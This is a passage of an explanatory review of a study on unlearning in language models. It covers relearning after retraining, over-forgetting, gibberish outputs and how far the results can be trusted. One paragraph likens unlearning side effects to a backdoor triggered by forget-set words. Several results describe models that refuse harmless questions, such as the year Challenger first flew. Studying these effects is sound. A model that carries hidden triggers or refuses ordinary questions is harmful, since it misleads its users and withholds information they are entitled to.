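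The second variant left out the word "Unfortunately," at the start of the refusal. It scored 8% before retraining and 48% after. The opening word is unrelated to the Challenger facts, so it should matter little if the method worked by erasing them. Its effect makes more sense if the scores largely reflect how firmly the model has learned to refuse. However, these are single runs on 25 facts, and a small change to the target can alter training in other ways.

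Peleg and colleagues also retrained models that had unlearned all four topics at once. The table shows the percentage of the 100 facts that any version revealed before and after retraining.

| Method | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after | Ministral 3B, before | Ministral 3B, after | Qwen 9B, before | Qwen 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 38 | 62 | 36 | 53 | 53 | 57 |
| JensUn | 8 | 18 | 20 | 45 | 4 | 20 |
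| NPO | 35 | 51 | 62 | 54 | 43 | 39 |
| PDU | 62 | 66 | 64 | 71 | 38 | 62 |
| JensUn++ | 8 | 11 | 0 | 23 | 10 | 12 |

On all three models, JensUn++ had the lowest score after retraining, as the researchers emphasise. Its rises of two points on Qwen and three on Llama mean little, because NPO's score fell by more than that on two models. The Ministral result matters more, because that model produced none of the 100 facts under any version of any question, then produced 23 after training on other material. A few of these could be lucky guesses, since each fact gets about 90 attempts and no reference model went through the same retraining. Guessing is unlikely to account for all 23, so most must still have been in the weights when the model scored zero.

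After unlearning with JensUn, the model recovered more here than in the method's first tests, where Singh and colleagues found little recovery after a long unlearning run. The sentence structure of SUITE's retain questions may be part of the reason. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes recovery after harmless training to similar sentence structure. One of its examples pairs a forgotten sentence about an invented person's employer with the same sentence about a different person and company. SUITE's retain set contains dozens of questions built this way, so retraining on it is a harder test than retraining on ordinary text.

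### What the models lost besides the disaster

Unlearning can also spread too far, which Peleg and colleagues call over-forgetting. After training on direct questions only, every method damaged the model's other knowledge of the shuttle. The original model answered 44% of the tier 0 questions. After unlearning, it answered 16% with NPO, 12% with PDU, and none with the other four methods, including JensUn++. *Challenger* first flew in 1983, a fact unrelated to the disaster, but when asked for the year, the JensUn++ model replied that it was unable to verify this information.

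With the full SUITE training set, which includes tier 0 questions, JensUn++ kept 36%, down from 44% originally. So how far a refusal spreads depends heavily on which neighbouring facts the developer thinks to include. *RippleBench* (2025) found a similar pattern for hazardous biology, where accuracy dropped on topics close to the unlearned material and, for nearly all methods, recovered on more distant ones.

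A retain test that reuses training questions can hide this damage. NPO, GradDiff and PDU train the model on the right answers to the retain questions, so the model may memorise them. After NPO, the model's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on the questions it had trained on, but fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions about the same five topics.

Other methods besides RMU also had trouble with the ten harmless questions about the word "Challenger". JensUn, which was trained to answer "No idea", used the word "No" in six of its ten replies, and some of those were just "No" repeated. GradDiff produced mostly broken text, whether or not the word was capitalized. NPO mentioned the disaster twice without being asked about it. PDU and JensUn++ gave fluent answers throughout, even though their training had included no harmless uses of the word.

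*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares such errors to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model. In this case, the trigger is words from the forget set. The comparison fits RMU very well but NPO only loosely, since most of NPO's replies remained readable.

Gibberish is common on the forgotten topics themselves. The next table shows Llama after unlearning the four topics in turn. The gibberish column gives the share of replies to forget questions that a judge model found incoherent. People disagreed with the judge in only four of 278 cases.

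| Method | Facts revealed | Gibberish | Tier 0 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 84.1% | 17.3% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 25.3% |
| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| PDU | 33% | 79.6% | 30.7% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% | 38.7% |

JensUn ranks second if we count only the facts revealed, but more than three quarters of its replies are incoherent. On Qwen, it revealed slightly fewer facts than JensUn++ (2% against 3%), but 92% of its replies were gibberish. The clearest advantage of JensUn++ is its lack of gibberish, which makes the model more usable and keeps it from inventing harmful claims about real people.

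The Ministral model that revealed nothing before retraining had also lost nearby facts. Its tier 0 accuracy had fallen from 38.7% to 22.7%, which suggests that its perfect score came partly from refusing too much.

### How far to trust the results

With 25 facts, each counts for four percentage points. If the facts were a random sample of everything a model knew about the disaster, a score of 0% would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the same test revealing up to 11% of the rest. After training on direct questions, the count is one fact for JensUn++ and three for JensUn, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the four topics, the counts are three and 14, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

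The settings are a more serious problem. Peleg and colleagues chose each method's learning rate and loss weights on the *Challenger* topic by looking at the same forget scores that they report, including those for indirect questions. With JensUn++, the model revealed 96% of the facts at a learning rate of one millionth and none at three millionths. The *Challenger* scores after SUITE training therefore show what each method can do when someone tunes it to the test. The other three topics are a fairer guide, because the researchers reused the *Challenger* settings for them. After Llama unlearned the topics in turn with JensUn++, it revealed none of the facts about Salem or Steve Jobs and 12% of those about Britney Spears.

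The researchers also designed the method that performed best, but they gave the competing methods a similar search for good settings. They also shared one of their own improvements with them, which pairs each forget question with a retain question of the same form. This cut GradDiff's worst-case score from 40% to 4% and PDU's from 72% to 36%. The comparison looks reasonably fair, though an independent group might have tuned the older methods more thoroughly.

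All three models are small, with three to nine billion weights. A larger model may store each fact through more connections and answer indirect questions better, so a pass at this size may not hold for larger models.

SUITE includes ten kinds of adversarial prompt, such as French and Spanish translations, role-play, riddles and scrambled words. When models unlearned the topics one after another, these prompts raised the worst-case score by at most two points. This small increase is limited evidence of forgetting, because the prompts are all variants of the direct question, which every method had trained against. Indirect and reverse questions revealed more in most cases. SUITE has no tests of activations, no questions about what follows from the facts a model keeps, and no comparison with a model that never learned about the disaster.

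### From results to claims

The table lists the strongest claim about a single fact that each pattern of results supports. A claim about a whole topic can be no stronger than the weakest claim supported for any of its facts.

| Pattern of results | Example from SUITE | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The original model couldn't supply the fact either | Two of the 25 *Challenger* facts | None |
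| The model fails the training questions but answers a rewording | NPO after direct-only training, up to four facts | Surface suppression |
| The model fails every rewording but answers an indirect question that requires the fact | RMU after direct-only training, 19 facts | Paraphrase resistance; conceptual removal is refuted |
| The model fails every question, with gibberish on the topic and heavy losses nearby | GradDiff after unlearning four topics, most facts | Paraphrase resistance, which general damage may explain |
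| The model refuses every question, including harmless ones about the same subject | JensUn++ after direct-only training, most facts | Paraphrase resistance; conceptual removal remains open |
| The model fails every question, but the fact returns after training on other material | JensUn++ on Ministral, up to 23 of 100 facts | Paraphrase resistance; conceptual removal is refuted unless the answer was a guess |
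| The model fails every question, keeps nearby facts, does no better or worse than a reference model on forced choices, and doesn't recover after retraining | None | Conceptual removal, as far as the tested routes go |
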